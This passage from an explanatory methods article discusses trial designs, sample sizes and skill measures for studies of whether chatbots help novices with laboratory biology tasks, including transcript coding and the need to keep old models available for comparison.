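In the two-by-two trial, each of the four averages comes from only $N/4$ people and has a variance of $4\sigma^2/N$. The interaction uses all four averages, so its standard error is

$$\sqrt{4 \times \frac{4\sigma^2}{N}} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}},$$

which is twice as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of participants, so halving this one takes four times as many people. A trial of 153 becomes a trial of 612. The research-methods blog Data Colada gives the same arithmetic for a 100-person experiment, which needs at least 400 people once it includes a second factor.

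The multiple of four applies only if training doubles the uplift that untrained people get from the chatbot, which is a lot to expect from a short course. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) gets its multiple of 16 by assuming that the interaction is half the size of the main effect. That would quadruple the required sample again, to about 2,450 participants. The 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000.

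The figure of 612 people is based on the assumption that 153 were enough to detect the uplift itself, but the Active Site trial was planned for a much larger effect than it found. The table shows roughly how many people a trial would need to detect three sizes of uplift, using the usual calculation and the 90% chance of detection that Hong and colleagues aimed for.

| Uplift to be detected | Two arms | Two-by-two, if training doubles the uplift |
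|---|---|---|
| Core tasks: from 18.8% to 40.4% (the planned effect) | 150 | 600 |
| Growing cells: from 55% to 69% (the observed difference) | 430 | 1,700 |
| Core tasks: from 6.6% to 12.3% (double the odds) | 870 | 3,500 |

A laboratory trial of even 600 people would be hard to run. Hong and colleagues' participants already worked in morning and afternoon shifts to share the benches. Running four groups of 150 one after another would take 32 weeks, and the models would probably change in that time unless the researchers kept using an old one. Righetti says most of the original trial's $1.9 million cost was fixed, so quadrupling the participants wouldn't quadruple the cost, but the trial would still need more pay, materials and bench space.

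### What cheaper designs give up

A trial without the trained internet group would need about 230 people, with 77 in each of the three remaining groups. Researchers would measure the effect of training by comparing trained and untrained chatbot users. They would have to assume that the course does not help people without a chatbot. If the course also taught general skills, such as breaking a problem into parts or checking sources, researchers would count those as skill with chatbots.

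Dropping the internet arm brings the number back to about 153. Everyone would get the same model, and half would also get the course. This trial couldn't measure uplift, but it would test whether inexperience holds people back, which the early trials left open. It is probably the most efficient design for that purpose.

A trial could also need fewer participants if each person did some tasks with the chatbot and some without it, and only the training was randomised. Comparing each person's scores with their own removes much of the variation between people. If a person's scores with and without the chatbot have a correlation of 0.5, a trial of 153 people measures the effect of training as precisely as a two-by-two trial of 612. But people remember what the chatbot taught them. The design could still suit written tasks like OpenAI's five, which covered separate subjects and came in random order.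 It would suit a laboratory trial badly, because a participant who learned to grow cells with a chatbot in the first month would still know how in the second.

Researchers could also randomise training in a computer-based test. Bean and colleagues' study of medical advice had almost 1,300 participants, so large on-screen trials are feasible. The result wouldn't cover bench work, where a person has to notice what went wrong before asking about it. AI companies could offer a tutorial to a random half of their new users. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues similarly suggested that academics use the staggered release of new products as a natural experiment. Such a study could include millions of people, but, as with the usage records, nobody would know which answers in private conversations were right.

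Paskov and colleagues report a proposal to use AI agents as participants in pilot studies, mainly to find faults in the tasks. Agents would cost less than human participants, but they may behave quite differently, so they are poorly suited to measuring how people misuse a chatbot.

### Measuring skill inside an ordinary trial

Researchers could start by testing participants' chatbot skill, without enlarging the trial. Hong and colleagues only asked participants to rate their own skill. Each volunteer could use a chatbot to solve a problem from outside biology with a known answer, chosen so that the model's first reply is usually vague or wrong. The score would reflect whether they follow up on a vague reply or notice a wrong one.

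Some researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed already filter recruits by proficiency or balance the arms on earlier experience. The Active Site trial balanced its arms only on whether people preferred mornings or afternoons. A test score would be a better measure for filtering or balancing, and for checking whether skilled users gain more. But that check means testing another interaction, and skilled users may also be better at reasoning in general.

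A second skill test at the end would be more informative, because it would show directly whether practice makes people better at using chatbots. Participants were randomly assigned to have a chatbot or not for eight weeks, so any extra improvement in the LLM arm would be an effect of using one. Comparing the two arms would require no more participants than a trial of uplift would for an effect of the same size.

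Researchers can also find the point at which answers were lost, provided that they save the conversations and can still run the same model. In the invented example from the first section, the model answered a well-put question correctly with probability $m = 0.80$, the user put the question well with probability $q = 0.6$, and the user acted on a right answer with probability $t = 0.7$. A trial that reports only success rates can't separate these. Three further measurements could:

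- Experts write the questions and the model answers them alone, which gives $m$, or 80%.
- The model answers the participants' own messages again, several times each, which gives $mq$, or 48%.
- Researchers count how often participants acted on a right answer from the model, which gives $mqt$, or about 34%.

The fall from 80% to 48% is due to poor questions, and the fall from 48% to 34% is due to distrust and giving up. In a laboratory trial, researchers can make the same comparison for decisions with a known right answer, such as which items to request from the stock list. The second measurement is rough because a follow-up message depends on the reply that prompted it, so researchers have to replay each message with the conversation before it.

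Separating user skill from model capability also requires a model that hasn't changed. A researcher told Paskov and colleagues that, during planning for a study, a model began refusing many more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available.

Reading the transcripts would show which of the four habits hurt participants' results. Two biologists could mark each conversation separately, without knowing whether the participant succeeded, and report how often they agreed. They would note whether the participant left out information the model needed, asked again after an incomplete reply, or passed over a correct answer. To identify the fourth habit, abandoning a workable approach, they would also need the laboratory notebooks, because a participant may stop chatting once the problem is solved. Hong and colleagues kept the notebooks, search histories and chat logs,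 so researchers could do some of this analysis on the 2025 trial.

Reading every transcript would be difficult because the LLM arm sent something like 65,000 prompts, at 23 per person per day. Biologists could read a random sample, say ten conversations from each of the 77 people. Software could label the rest, but Zhang and colleagues' labels show that this can be unreliable. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers who use a model as a grader to report whether they checked it against human experts or another automated grader and, if so, how well the two agreed. Researchers who label transcripts with software could report the same.

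*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that these studies should prioritise description over statistical power because nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no answer from them. Coding the transcripts of a randomised trial would provide that description while keeping the comparison group.

### Skilled users, and new users with an old model

RAND included one team of three experienced LLM users without biology expertise, but its result is hard to interpret because no team of similar people worked with the internet alone. A better trial would recruit perhaps 150 people who do well on the skill test and know little biology, then randomly assign them to a chatbot or to the internet alone. This would measure uplift for people close to the patient attacker of the worst-case view. If they gained as little as ordinary novices, inexperience with chatbots would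 be an unlikely explanation for the early results. If they gained much more, the cause could still be the persistence or general ability that often comes with chatbot skill, and only randomised training could separate those traits from the skill itself.

To separate changes in users from changes in models over the years, researchers need to test new participants with an old model. Suppose a trial in 2025 finds an uplift of 5 points. In 2027, researchers recruit similar people for the same tasks and divide them among the 2025 model, a 2027 model and the internet alone. If the uplift is 9 points with the old model and 25 with the new one, about 4 points of the increase come from the users and 16 from the model. Each trial needs its own internet-only group because the internet changes too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that search engines now include AI and return some pages written by chatbots.

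Righetti suggests a "continuous" trial for periods when governments need constant evidence, with new participants joining as new models appear. He says that adding a model is straightforward once participants have been recruited. If every intake included a group using the original model, the trial would track users' skill as well as the models' ability. Changes between intakes would again be differences between differences, so detecting small improvements would take several intakes.

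Developers would have to keep the old model available and unaltered, and several of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees want them to guarantee this. Even then, an old model may not be a fair test of new users. People used to tools that ask for missing details might give a 2025 chatbot too little information and do worse with it than people did in 2025, even though they had become better at using newer tools.
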